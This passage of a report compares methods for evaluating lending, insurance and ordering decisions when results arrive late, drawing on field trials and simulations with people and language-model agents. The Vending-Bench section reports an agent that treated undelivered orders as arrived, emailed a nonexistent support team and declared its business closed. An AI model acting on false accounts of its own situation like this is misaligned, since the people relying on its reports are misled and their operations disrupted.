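Lee and Lee added unemployment and other economic measures to their model to deal with such changes, but they warn that it still assumes the economy will follow past patterns. The fitted model, for example, links higher house prices to more defaults, although rising prices normally help a borrower in trouble to sell and repay. A few unusual years of data are probably not enough to separate the effect of house prices from everything else that was changing.

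Early repayment also causes a problem because analysts often treat paid-off loans as censored. This assumes that the borrowers who repaid early would otherwise have been as likely to default as those who still have loans. If the safest borrowers refinance first, the default rates at later loan ages come from a riskier group, and the model will overstate defaults for the vintage as a whole.

### Completing an insurer's claims

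Insurers have their own version of the vintage curve, the *chain ladder*, which applies to money instead of the number of defaults. They add up the claims for each year's accidents and record how the total grows. In this example, the figures in italics are estimates:

| Year of accident | Claims after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 100 | 150 | 165 |
| 2023 | 120 | 180 | *198* |
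| 2024 | 130 | *195* | *214.5* |

The insurer first calculates how much claims grow from one column to the next. *On the impact of outliers in loss reserving* (2022) gives the standard formula, which divides the sum of one column by the sum of the previous one, using only the years that have both figures. The first growth factor is (150 + 180) / (100 + 120) = 1.5, and the second is 165 / 150 = 1.1. The insurer then multiplies each year's latest total by the growth factors for its remaining columns, so the estimate for 2024 is 130 × 1.5 × 1.1 = 214.5.

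If premiums for 2024 were 300, the loss ratio is 43% on the claims so far and 71.5% on the projection. An insurer that judged its new prices by the first figure would believe it had 57% of its premiums left for expenses and profit, when it probably has less than 30%. The multiplication also magnifies chance differences in when claims arrive, so one extra claim of 10 in the first year adds 16.5 to the projected total, even if it was a fluke.

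The example assumes that claims stop growing after three years. *Supervising the Chain Ladder* (2026) similarly assumes that all claims have stopped growing by the last period in the table. Liability claims may still be growing after ten years, so the insurer has to add a further factor for growth it has never observed.

The method also assumes that all claims develop alike. *Claim Reserving via Inverse Probability Weighting* (2023) formally states the condition that individual characteristics must not affect how long customers take to report claims or how long the insurer takes to settle them. A new underwriting model can violate this condition by changing who gets insured, which is its purpose.

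Suppose the insurer has two groups of customers. One group mostly claims for damage, and its first-year total eventually grows by a factor of 1.2. The other mostly claims for injuries, and its total triples. In 2022 first-year claims were 75 for the first group and 25 for the second. They grew to 90 and 75, which make up the 165 in the table. In 2024 a new model brings in more of the second group, so the first-year claims of 130 are split evenly between the two groups. They will grow to 78 and 195, a total of 273, and the true loss ratio will be 91%. The chain ladder still gives 71.5%, and the insurer won't see the first sign of trouble in these figures until the end of 2025.

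The chain ladder can also overestimate claims. If the new model had cut the injury group to a tenth of first-year claims, the final loss ratio would be 60%, and the chain ladder would hide the improvement. Faster claims handling also inflates the projection. If the insurer automates its payments and pays 156 in the first year instead of 130, the projection rises to 257.4 even though customers will claim no more than before.

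Simulations show that such violations can cause large errors. *SynthETIC* (2020) generated artificial claims that departed from the assumptions in several ways. The chain ladder, applied to the first 40 quarters, predicted later results very poorly. In the simulated data of *Reinforcement Learning for Micro-Level Claims Reserving* (2026), claims that were slow to settle became larger over the years. The settled claims from recent periods were mostly quick ones, so estimates based on them fell further short for each later period. Both simulations had these problems built in, so they do not show how often real insurers face them.

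An insurer can keep a separate table for each group, though this makes the growth factors noisier. *A machine learning approach based on survival analysis for IBNR frequencies* (2023) derives the factors from hazard rates for reporting a claim, which can vary with the claim's characteristics. Both methods work only if the insurer has recorded the characteristic that matters, which may be hard to identify when a machine-learning model selects customers on combinations of many traits.

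Retailers can use the same arithmetic early in a season to forecast its total sales. If coats usually reach 40% of their final sales by week four, a shop that has sold 2,000 by then can expect to sell 5,000 over the season. The forecast fails if the shop runs out of coats, because stock then limits sales and they no longer measure demand.

### Forecasting from early signs

A missed first payment is a surrogate measure for default, but a lender needs to know how much weight to give it. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measures into one forecast of the final result. Let *S* be the early measures, such as missed payments and account balances in the first three months, *X* the application and *Y* the final result. The lender takes older loans that have finished and fits a model for

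μ(S, X) = E[Y | S, X]

This prediction is called the *surrogate index*. The lender then assigns new applicants at random to the old or new system, waits three months and calculates the index for each applicant. The difference between the two groups' average indexes is the estimated effect of the new system on the final result.

The key condition, *surrogacy*, is that the system affects the final result only in ways that the early measures capture. Formally, *Y* must be independent of *W*, the system that handled the case, given *S* and *X*. This means that borrowers with the same application and early record must default equally often whichever system approved them. The method also requires that applicants be assigned to systems fairly and that early measures predict final results for the new loans as they did for the old ones, a condition called *comparability*.

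Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California in the 1980s. The programme had assigned people at random, and researchers had followed them for nine years. Athey and colleagues set aside the later results for one site, Riverside, and tried to estimate them from the relationship between early and late results at three other sites. The programme had actually raised average employment at Riverside by 6.4 percentage points over the nine years. An index based on the first six quarters gave 6.1 points. Averaging the effect over those six quarters gave 11.7 points, because the programme's benefits later faded.

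The estimate was far off when the index used too few early measures. With only one quarter of data, it was 1.1 points with a standard error of 0.3. The small standard error made the estimate look precise, so a lender that had only this figure would have had no warning that it was wrong.

Because they had the full records, Athey and colleagues could also test the conditions. Surrogacy held approximately from about the fifth quarter. Comparability did not hold, but with six quarters of data the discrepancy was only about one percentage point and the estimate was still accurate. Without assuming surrogacy, the six quarters of data could only place the effect between −18.6 and +12.4 points. Almost all the precision therefore comes from the surrogacy assumption, which a lender with only early results for its new system cannot test.

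Surrogacy could easily fail in lending. Suppose that 10% of borrowers miss a payment in the first three months. Of these, 32% default within a year, compared with 2% of the rest, so the overall default rate is 5%. A new model favours applicants who have some savings but insecure jobs. Only 6% of them miss an early payment, so an index based on missed payments predicts a default rate of 6% × 32% + 94% × 2%, or 3.8%. But these borrowers are paying out of savings, which run out later in the year. If 4% of those with clean early records default, instead of 2%, the true rate is 5.7%, which is worse than the original 5% even though the index shows an improvement.

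*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) discusses this kind of reversal, known as the surrogate paradox. It also points out that surrogacy can fail even when the early measures capture the whole effect, if something unrecorded, which in lending could be help from relatives, influences both early and late results. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes another method for such cases. A simpler improvement in the savings example would be to add account balances to the early measures, since a shrinking balance would reveal the problem before the first missed payment.

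Online companies have much more experience with surrogates than lenders do. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop of 26 experts, mostly from such companies. Most participants thought that early and late effects rarely go in opposite directions. In one exception, Facebook removed some of its measures of content quality for a random group of users, and their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years.

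The evidence from single companies is also fairly encouraging. According to Sigerson and colleagues, launch decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months in 95% of 200 Netflix experiments. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) argues that faster testing is worth the loss of reliability. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates from a surrogate index matched those from actual 18-month revenue after the first month, while choosing customers by their early revenue alone did not detectably beat existing practice. But a lender cannot take back its loans the way a website can undo a bad change the following week. Two weeks is also a quarter of the two months used in the Netflix comparison, whereas three months is at most a twelfth of the three years or more that a mortgage may take to go wrong.

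Participants in the workshop generally agreed that a surrogate works well only for the kind of change the company has tested it on, and that validating one requires at least a few experiments that run for the full period. One participant warned that a company can spoil a measure by trying to improve it, for example by sending users a notification every seven days when the measure is activity after seven days. A lender may likewise spoil its count of missed first payments if its agent phones every borrower just before the first payment is due.

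### Training on early or late defaults

The choice of measure also affects how a lender trains its models. In *DeRisk*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared training labels using credit reports and repayment records for about 583,000 customers of a Chinese lender. A short-term label marked people who were more than 30 days late on an early instalment, while a long-term label marked lateness over a 12-month period. They tested every model on the short-term label. A neural network trained on the long-term label had an AUC of 0.650, compared with 0.636 for one trained on the short-term label.

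One likely reason the wrong label gave the better model is that bad cases were about five times as common under the long-term label, so the network had more of them to learn from. Liang and colleagues also argue that a 12-month label is less sensitive to passing economic changes. They estimate that a gain of 0.01 in AUC cuts bad debts by about 5%, so the difference between the models would matter.

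However, the test used only short-term results, so it does not show which label better predicts long-term default. It may also have used long-term labels that were not yet available when it began. The training data ran from August 2020 to May 2021, and the test began in June 2021. If the 12 months run from the start of each loan, no loan in the training data would have had a complete long-term label by then.

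There is little later evidence. *PDx* (Amed, Chan and Banerjee, 2025) replayed three sets of past loans to measure how much models deteriorated after deployment. AUC fell by 4% for US personal loans, where the label covered 12 months, and by 16% for Indian motorcycle and scooter loans, where it covered three. This only weakly supports the argument that labels covering longer periods are more stable, because the two lenders differed in so many other ways.

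### Running two models side by side

Amed and colleagues set out mainly to test *champion-challenger comparison*. The champion is the model in use, and challengers are possible replacements. At each update, their system trains new challengers, either on all the data so far or only on recent data. It then compares every model on the latest loans whose results are known and uses the best one. After 12 monthly rounds on the US personal loans, the original model had an AUC of 0.679 and the updated one 0.701. On small-business loans, the figures after 12 quarterly rounds were 0.889 and 0.948. Their published figures for the Indian loans are inconsistent.

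This kind of comparison uses past loans, so it excludes everyone the lender refused. With a 12-month label, it also shows only which model was best for last year's borrowers.

A lender can instead compare the models live by sending a random share of applications to the challenger. Both models' loans are then made under the same economic conditions. Unlike vintage curves, this comparison rules out a recession as the explanation if the challenger's loans do worse than the champion's from the same months.

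For the large lender, a live trial would also have been much cheaper than switching at once. If the challenger handled a tenth of the lending, it would make 1,000 loans a month. The lender would need about 3,500 of these loans to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in defaults from 5% to 6%, so it could run the trial for four months, then stop and wait a year for the last results. If defaults did rise to 6%, the trial's 4,000 loans would produce 40 extra defaults and cost the lender $240,000, compared with $7.2 million for switching everyone. But if the challenger were better, the lender would give up most of the benefit for 16 months.

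The small lender, which makes 500 loans a month, is again worse off. Even if it split its lending equally between the models, it would need about 6,400 loans from each. Making those loans would take over two years, and they would need another year to mature.

Before a live trial, a lender can run the new system in *shadow mode*, where it receives real applications and records what it would have done while the old system continues to decide. Staff can quickly find misread documents, missing data and strange refusals. Shadow mode is especially useful for an agent because, before any money moves, staff can inspect a payment or an order it would have made.

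Shadow mode does not shorten the wait for results, and it provides results only for applicants the old system approved. Suppose that out of 1,000 applicants, both systems would approve 550, and each would approve another 50 whom the other would refuse. The lender eventually learns how the old system's 50 performed. If 12% of them default, the new system was probably right to reject them. But the lender doesn't learn how the new system's 50 would have performed, and their default rate could be even higher.

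### Lending to people the model would refuse

The only direct way to learn how applicants below a lender's cut-off would repay is to lend to some of them. The lender can approve a small random share of these applicants on normal terms and track them like other borrowers. This is the most reliable remedy for selective labels, because chance alone decides which of these applicants' results the lender sees.

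Suppose the large lender approves 60% of its applicants and so refuses about 6,700 people a month. If it instead approved a random 1% of those people, it would make about 800 extra loans a year. Suppose 20% of these borrowers default. Each default costs $6,000, and each repaid loan must earn about $526 for the lender to make its usual average of $200 a loan. The lender would therefore lose an average of about $780 on each extra loan, or $620,000 in total, which is 2.6% of its annual profit of $24 million.

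In return, the lender learns that about 17% to 23% of the people it refuses would default. This narrows the range of possible default rates among all its applicants from 3–43% to 10–12%.

Finding out whether the model is wrong about a particular group is harder. If 100 of the 800 are self-employed and six default, their default rate of 6% is below the lender's break-even point of about 8%. But with so few loans, the true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 13%. To narrow that range, the lender would have to continue the random approvals for several years or include more self-employed people in them. It could save money by concentrating on applicants just below the cut-off, but it would then learn little about those far below it.

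Defaults also harm borrowers. In this example, 160 people damage their credit records by defaulting on loans that the lender expected to refuse. Rules on affordable lending may also prevent a lender from approving someone it believes cannot repay. Small loans and a minimum standard for all applicants would limit the harm, but the lender would learn nothing about people below that standard or about how the others would handle larger loans.

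### Matching methods to problems

| Problem | Method | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Recent loans are still running | Vintage curves and survival models | New borrowers may default on a different schedule |
| Recent claims are incomplete | Chain ladder | A new mix of customers changes the growth factors |
| The final result is years away | Surrogate index | The new system may affect results in ways that early measures miss |
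| Results have changed and the cause is unclear | Live champion-challenger comparison | Small lenders may wait years for an answer |
| A new system may make basic errors | Shadow mode | Applicants whom only the new system would approve produce no results |
| Refused applicants have no results | Random approvals | Some borrowers default on loans they would not otherwise have had |

A lender can combine these methods, for example by applying a survival model to a live trial for an early estimate, then checking that estimate against the full results. None of them can show how a model's borrowers would fare in a future recession. A live trial in 2019 could have compared two models fairly under that year's conditions, and the winner might still have done worse in 2020.

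## Laboratory and simulation experiments with delayed feedback

A live trial of a lending model lasts until the loans mature, but a simulated year of inventory ordering can take minutes. Researchers can watch people or language-model agents make a long series of decisions with delayed results, repeat the series under identical conditions and add up the costs. Nearly all of these experiments are about inventory, so they provide only indirect evidence about lending and insurance.

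### People in the beer game

The best-known experiment uses the *beer distribution game*, a teaching exercise from MIT. Four players run a supply chain as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week, every player ships beer to the next stage down the chain and decides how much to order from the stage above, or, for the factory, how much to brew. Beer takes at least three weeks to arrive, and longer if the supplier has run out. Each week, a case in stock costs $0.50 and a case owed to a customer costs $1. Only the retailer sees how much the public buys, and the players may not talk to each other.

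*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman 1987, published in a journal in 1989) analysed 11 games played by 44 students and executives. Sterman drew these from 48 games after discarding those with serious bookkeeping errors, which were slightly more common in the worst games. Customer demand rose from 4 cases a week to 8 in week five and stayed there until the game ended at about week 36. The average team's costs were $2,028. A simple ordering rule, with settings that Sterman had tuned to this pattern of demand, would have cost $204.

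The swings in orders grew along the supply chain. The largest weekly order averaged 15 cases for retailers, 19 for wholesalers, 27 for distributors and 32 for factories, although consumers never bought more than 8 cases a week. Economists call this growth the *bullwhip effect*.

Sterman found that a short formula described most players' orders well:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × goods on order)

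Here α is the share of any shortfall that the player tries to correct each week, and β is the share of the goods already on order that the player takes into account. The best value of β was 1. The players' average was 0.34, and only five of the 44 took into account more than two-thirds of the goods they had on order.

In a simplified example, a shop keeps 12 cases of beer in stock and sells 4 a week. Beer ordered at the end of one week arrives three weeks later. From week 1 onward, customers buy 8 cases a week. One buyer orders whatever she has just sold, plus enough to bring her stock back to 12, and ignores the beer on its way. Another buyer orders whatever she has just sold, plus enough to bring her stock and the beer on its way to a combined 28 cases, made up of 12 in stock and two weeks' orders of 8.

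| Week | Stock, ignoring goods on order | New order | Stock, counting goods on order | New order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| 5 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| 6 | 24 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 7 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 8 |

Both shelves are empty by the end of week 3, because no order could have arrived sooner. The first buyer watches her stock fall and orders more each week, so 64 cases arrive between weeks 4 and 7, when she sells only 32. She then orders nothing for four weeks, and by week 12 her shelf is empty again. Her supplier has seen orders climb from 4 to 20 and then drop to zero, while the public bought 8 every week. If the supplier reacts in the same way, the factory's orders will swing even more.

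A lender can make the same mistake. Suppose it tightens its criteria in January because defaults are rising. Defaults will keep rising for months because they come from loans it has already made. If it concludes that the January change was too weak and tightens again, it will end up refusing good borrowers.

After the game, Sterman's players sketched what they thought customers had bought. Most drew purchases rising to between 12 and 40 cases and then collapsing. They blamed customers for swings that they and their teammates had caused, and many said that better forecasts would have helped. Forecasts would not have helped the buyer in the example, who knew from the first week exactly what customers wanted. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) ran a later version of the game in which they told every player how demand varied, and the bullwhip effect still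 appeared.

Sterman suggested that the problem in real markets is that each firm may not know what its competitors have ordered or started to build. He didn't think that real managers forget their own orders.

Other experiments varied the delay. In *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks* (Diehl, 1989), people adjusted a stock on a computer, and after a lag their decisions also altered the disturbance they were trying to offset. Diehl varied the strength of that side effect and the length of the lag. *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making* (Diehl and Sterman, 1995) studied the same question. In experiments of this type, people have generally done worse than simple rules when their decisions had delayed and indirect effects.

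### Language-model agents in the same game

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, put a language model in each of the four seats and compared its costs with those of student teams at Georgia Tech. Over 20 weeks, the student teams' costs averaged $3,207. Agents built on GPT-5 mini, with no special preparation, averaged $2,142, and agents built on a small open Qwen model averaged $728. (Long and colleagues call this model Qwen-3 4B in their text and Qwen2.5 3B in their detailed results.) When the researchers capped the Qwen agents' spending and showed all four what customers were buying, the average fell to $652, about 80% below the students'.

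The students' average overstates most teams' costs because four of the 11 teams ran up more than $4,700 each. The median team's costs were $1,735, and seven teams beat GPT-5 mini's average. The result for Qwen is more solid, since only one student team beat Qwen's average without preparation and none beat $652.

Students are also an easy benchmark to beat. Sterman's simple rule cost $204 over about 36 weeks. The Qwen agents averaged $952 over 25 weeks, even after Long and colleagues had trained them specially for the game, with the same pattern of demand and the same charges for stock and backlog. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because Sterman tuned his rule to that pattern of demand and the two versions of the game may differ in detail.

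The average also conceals how much the agents' results varied. Long and colleagues ran the 25-week game 30 times with each set of agents, keeping the demand and the instructions identical:

| Agents | Average cost | Most expensive run |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | $4,026 | $8,912 |
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 |
| Qwen | $1,585 | $2,847 |
| Qwen with a spending limit | about $1,240 | about $1,570 |
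| Qwen after special training | $952 | $1,353 |

A company that chose GPT-5 mini for its average cost could have paid more than twice what it expected. A language model's output is partly random, so two runs can differ slightly in the first few weeks. Those differences change each agent's stock and backlog, which changes its later orders, and the gap between runs widens with time and with distance from the customer. Runs also diverged when customers bought exactly 4 cases every week. Having the model answer each question 10 or 100 times and using the most common answer did not help. Long and colleagues conclude that the models had no consistent ordering policy, so combining their answers could not reveal one.

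Both remedies in the table worked, but each relied on something that a real company may lack. The spending limit was twice the public's total demand over the game, which no buyer knows in advance. The training had the model play many simulated games and reinforced orders that led to lower costs from the week they were placed to the end of the game. A simulator can show within seconds how an order turns out, but no lender has one that can show whether a particular borrower will repay. Training also depended on pooling the experience of all four stages. When Long and colleagues trained a separate model for each stage on that stage's own costs, the chain did worse than with no training.

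The wording of the instructions also affected costs. Long and colleagues replaced a general request to minimise costs with a more specific one to minimise a weighted average of backlog and holding costs. This cut costs by 44% for GPT-4o mini, an older model. Qwen's average cost rose by 70%, from $728 to $1,236, although they describe the effect on advanced models as negligible. A company could easily reword its instructions like this without thinking of it as a change to its ordering policy.

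Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, tested whether AI agents make the same mistake as Sterman's players. They used four models from DeepSeek and OpenAI, including GPT-5, and ran each set-up 32 times with random demand of 0 to 8 cases. Orders again varied more at each stage up the chain, and all the agents gave too little weight to goods on order. A simple rule that based its stock target on recent demand produced no statistically significant bullwhip effect.

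When Jiang and colleagues gave a stronger model to only the wholesaler, the distributor or the manufacturer, that agent's costs fell but the whole chain's costs rose. They attribute this partly to self-interest, though each agent's instructions were to minimise its own costs. A company that tested the upgraded agent alone would have seen its costs fall and missed the rise across the chain.

The two studies reached different conclusions about what information agents should see. Jiang and colleagues let every agent see the others' stock and backlogs, and orders became steadier for all four models. Median order variance fell from 18.7 to 11.1 for DeepSeek-V3 and from 13.9 to 11.9 for GPT-5. Long and colleagues found that similar information about stock helped little and often made the swings worse, while showing agents current consumer demand cut costs by 7% to 38%. The studies used different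 models and demand patterns, so each result could be right for its own set-up. A company would have to test how the agent it plans to use performs with the information it plans to share.

### Agents against standard ordering rules

Companies already have ordering rules that count goods on order, so an AI agent is only worth using if it improves on them. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with a standard rule of this kind on 1,320 simulated ordering problems, some built from the sales records of the clothing retailer H&M. The rule sets a target for stock plus goods on order, based on past demand, and orders enough to reach it, up to a cap. The score is profit as a share of what a shop would earn if it met all demand and never had stock left over.

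Delivery was immediate in a third of the problems and took a fixed four periods in another third. In the rest, each order was equally likely to take one, two or three periods or never arrive. The results below are for Gemini 3 Flash, and the first column averages the published scores for the two kinds of reliable delivery, immediate and fixed-delay.

| Who decides | Reliable delivery | Random delays and lost orders |
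|---|---|---|
| The rule alone | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| The language model alone | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| The model forecasts, the rule orders | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| The rule recommends, the model orders | 0.61 | 0.39 |

With reliable delivery, the language model alone did slightly worse than the rule. It was better at detecting trends and using general knowledge, such as when people buy swimwear, but it sometimes mistook random variation for a trend and tracked goods on order poorly. The rule could not detect lost orders, so it kept counting them as on their way. However, few suppliers lose a quarter of their orders, and the first column is more relevant to a company with dependable suppliers.

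The language model also barely responded to how expensive it was to run out of stock. It had stock left over in 74% of periods when the profit on a sale equalled the cost of holding an item for one period, and in 76% when the profit was 19 times that cost. Under the rule, the share rose from 47% to 60%. An agent that underwrites loans would need to make a similar trade-off between the cost of a default and the profit from a good loan, and a lender could test for this weakness without waiting for repayments.

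A company can also have a language model write an ordering rule once, instead of deciding every order. In *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced this one:

order = the smaller of the cap and max(0, T − m − γ√v)

*T* is the stock target, *m* is the stock the shop expects to have just before the new order arrives, and *v* measures how uncertain that expectation is. If γ is zero, this becomes a rule researchers already knew. If γ is negative, the shop orders more when its future stock is more uncertain. Because *m* includes deliveries on their way, the rule avoids the mistake Sterman's players made. Unlike an agent, the rule always gives the same order for the same inputs, so a company can test it on years of past demand before using it.

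### Running a simulated business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests more of the work of running a shop than choosing a quantity each week. An agent manages a simulated vending machine for months. It finds suppliers, orders by email, waits for the goods and tells a second agent to stock the machine.

The shortest run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, lasted about 18 simulated days. The agent treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, so its instructions to restock the machine failed. It then searched for a support team that did not exist, sent emails about an urgent business failure and announced that the business had closed. The simulation kept charging fees, and the agent sent more emails to complain about them. In its best run, the same model managed its suppliers competently. Newer models may no longer make this mistake, but the run shows how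 a single error about a delivery date can end an otherwise sound business.

The company Andon Labs has since released Vending-Bench 2, which lasts a simulated year, and an Arena version in which several agents compete, each running one vending machine. *AutoVend* (2026) uses a business with several sites to study how performance changes with the size of the business and over time. Other recent benchmarks cover a supermarket, online stores and a cross-border shop.

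Most of these tests score an agent mainly by how much money it has made by the end. *AutoVend* points out that a final result reveals little about why an agent succeeded or failed, and some newer benchmarks therefore trace gains and losses to particular actions. Anyone reviewing a real agent's past decisions faces the same difficulty. If a shop ends the year $5,000 down, the cause could be one disastrous order in March or a slightly wrong price all year, and each would need a different fix.

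### What the games leave out

The delays in these games are short. A beer-game player sees the result of an order after about three weeks and can then place about 30 more in the same game. A mortgage lender may replace its model before most of the defaults on the model's first loans occur.

The rules also stay the same. The cost of holding a case is $0.50 from the first week to the last, and no supplier goes bankrupt or changes its terms. Baek and colleagues varied demand and delivery, but only in ways they had thought of beforehand. Company records, such as those of Nike's planning failure, are better evidence of what goes wrong when a system meets conditions its designers did not foresee.

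Players also know how the game will score them, but a real shop that runs out of coats doesn't know whether the disappointed customer will come back next week or never. In Baek and colleagues' problems, a shop that has run out of stock still learns how much customers wanted to buy, whereas a real shop knows only what it sold. None of the games has an equivalent of the refused loan applicant, where the lender never learns whether the person would have repaid.

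The beer game is decades old and its standard demand pattern, 4 cases and then 8, appears in published work, so it is probably in language models' training data. A model's good score might partly reflect that exposure. Jiang and colleagues' version uses random demand, which makes this less of a problem, and their agents still over-ordered.

Failure in a game is more informative than success. An agent that loses track of deliveries in a simple simulation is unlikely to keep track of them in a real warehouse, while one that does well has only passed an easier test. Repeating the same case is also useful outside games. A lender could give its agent the same application 30 times. If the agent approved it 20 times and refused it 10, the lender would know before making a loan that the agent's decisions were inconsistent.

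### Reviewers who also wait for results

Companies often plan to deal with such failures by having a person check the agent's decisions. How useful the check is depends on how that person learned to judge them. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in 2009 that expert intuition deserves trust only when the situation is regular enough to be predictable and the expert has had the chance to learn its regularities through long practice with good feedback.

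A loan reviewer gets plenty of practice but little feedback. If she checks 20 applications a day, she will have judged about 5,000 before the first one reaches its 12-month result. Even if the lender tells her which loans defaulted, she will probably not remember the cases, and she will never learn whether the applicants she turned down would have repaid. She may become faster and more confident over the year without becoming more accurate.

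Experience doesn't always solve the problem, even when results arrive. In *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets*, people managed a simulated market repeatedly. Their average performance improved, but complicated feedback hurt experienced players as much as beginners. *Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments* reports an experiment in which people managed simulated software projects. Those who received *cognitive feedback*, which is information about how the parts of a task relate to each other rather than just about results, performed best. Sterman's players needed something similar. They could see from their stock records that they had too much beer, but not that their own earlier orders had caused it.

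The evidence in favour of human review comes from Baek and colleagues, who had 69 people play three of their ordering problems in a classroom. On these problems, the standard rule scored 0.38 alone and 0.47 when a person made the final decision. The language model working with the rule scored 0.48 alone and 0.53 when a person saw its recommendation and reasoning before deciding. People were especially useful when the model had failed to notice a lost order. When they could only give the agent general guidance every four periods, they added nothing, and the score was 0.46. This suggests that a company should let its reviewers decide individual orders rather than only give the agent general guidance, although Baek and colleagues caution that better models or a better interface could change the result.

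These players saw sales every period and could tell within a few periods that a delivery was missing. Their success is a reason to expect useful human review where feedback is quick, and field trials have tested human overrides in real stock ordering. The players' success is much weaker evidence that people can usefully review mortgages or liability policies, where results arrive late.

Even in lending, some of a reviewer's work gets quick feedback. If she suspects that the system misread an applicant's income, she can check the payslip and know within minutes whether she was right, so she can become good at finding such errors. If the lender also wants her to predict which borrowers will default, it could have her practise on applications it approved in the past, whose results she doesn't know, and tell her after each one whether the borrower defaulted. She could work through several years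 of results in a few weeks, and the lender would learn whether her judgement adds anything to the model's score.

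## Field trials of automated against human decisions

Around the start of 2013, a large US car-loan company began randomly assigning each application to either its human underwriters or an automated system. About two million applications led to some 141,000 loans. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, found that the automated system's loans earned 10.2% more profit than the underwriters' loans and defaulted 6.8% less often.

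The company buys its loans from car dealers. When a customer wants to borrow, the dealer sends the application to several lenders at once, and each one refuses it or bids for the loan. An underwriter therefore has to judge the borrower and also beat three to ten rivals on price. Most of these borrowers had poor credit. They paid about 19% interest on average, and nearly a quarter had defaulted by July 2019, when the data ended.

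According to the online appendix by Jansen and colleagues, the machine was a scoring model fitted by regression. The underwriters worked from written guidelines that sorted borrowers into risk tiers and set an interest rate for each tier. The trial therefore compared two sets of rules as well as comparing a machine with people. It had no group of underwriters who could see the model's output, though such a group might have done better than either the model or the underwriters alone.

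Profit here means the present value of what the lender received on a loan, minus what it paid for the loan, as a share of what it paid. The underwriters' loans made a profit of 26.4%, and the machine's made 2.7 percentage points more, or about $480 on an average loan of $17,800. Part of the gap came from the machine setting interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher, but that adds only about $4 to the monthly payment, or $300 over a full 69-month term, so it can't explain the whole gap. The machine's borrowers also defaulted less often, at about 22.1% compared with 23.7%, and the lender recovered slightly more from selling the cars of those who defaulted.

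### Where the underwriters lost money

The machine's lead over the underwriters was largest with the riskiest borrowers. It made 4.1 points more profit on borrowers in the lowest quarter of credit scores and 1.9 points more on those in the highest. Jansen and colleagues think that people struggle to weigh many risk factors at once, and that this matters most when a borrower's outcome is hard to predict.

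Another part of the gap came from loans just under a limit the company had set. To lend more than 125% of a car's value, an underwriter needed an exception and had to charge a higher rate. The underwriters' loans bunched just under that limit. *Human vs. Machine* (2020), an early draft of the paper by Jansen and colleagues, reports that underwriters were 6.4 times as likely as the machine to accept loans in that range. Many of those borrowers had a past bankruptcy, and the underwriters charged them too little for the risk.

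The underwriters' pay gave them a reason to do this. In a conference discussion of *Rise of the Machines*, Indarte (2021) notes that the company paid them an average of $41 per contract, plus a quarterly payment based on how their loans performed. An underwriter who fitted a risky borrower under the limit was more likely to win the bid and collect the $41, but the risk of default on such loans peaks about 24 months after they begin.

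Indarte also asks whether complex loans are easier to manipulate. If they are, the machine's advantage with risky borrowers may be due as much to how the underwriters were paid as to the limits of human attention. The lender might then have gained some of the same profit by changing the pay scheme instead of automating. The trial can't rule this out, because everyone in the human group worked under the same pay scheme.

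### A difference that took two years to appear

Jansen and colleagues also counted defaults at five loan ages, using only loans that were at least 36 months old when the data ended. The middle columns below come from the 2020 draft and cover about 91,500 loans. The last column comes from the published appendix and covers about 12,100 loans close to the 125% limit. It gives the difference between machine and underwriters for loans just below the limit, minus the same difference for other loans nearby.

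| Months since the loan began | Underwriters' loans in default | Machine's difference, all loans (points) | Extra difference just below the limit (points, standard error in brackets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3.3% | 0.0 | −0.4 (0.8) |
| 18 | 6.9% | −0.3 | −1.6 (1.1) |
| 24 | 11.6% | −0.8 | −4.3 (1.3) |
| 30 | 16.3% | −1.3 | −6.0 (1.4) |
| 36 | 20.5% | −1.7 | −8.0 (1.7) |

A lender that used a 12-month maturity window would have concluded that the machine and the underwriters were equally good at avoiding defaults. It might still have chosen the machine for its higher interest rates, which were visible from the first day, but it would not have known that the machine was also better at avoiding defaults.

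Near the limit, the estimates at 12 and 18 months cannot be distinguished from zero, with 95% ranges of about −2.0 to +1.2 points and −3.8 to +0.6 points. From 24 months onwards the whole range lies below zero, and at 36 months it runs from −11.3 to −4.7. The growth between the first and last rows is too large to be due to chance, but the change from 24 to 30 months could be, since each figure has a standard error of more than a point.

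The 12-month estimate can't be distinguished from zero, but it is also consistent with the machine having made a very large difference. The extra 8.0 points at 36 months equal about 38% of the average default rate for loans near the limit. If the machine had already been avoiding 38% of defaults at 12 months, when the average rate was 3.5%, the difference would have been 1.3 points, which is within the 12-month range.

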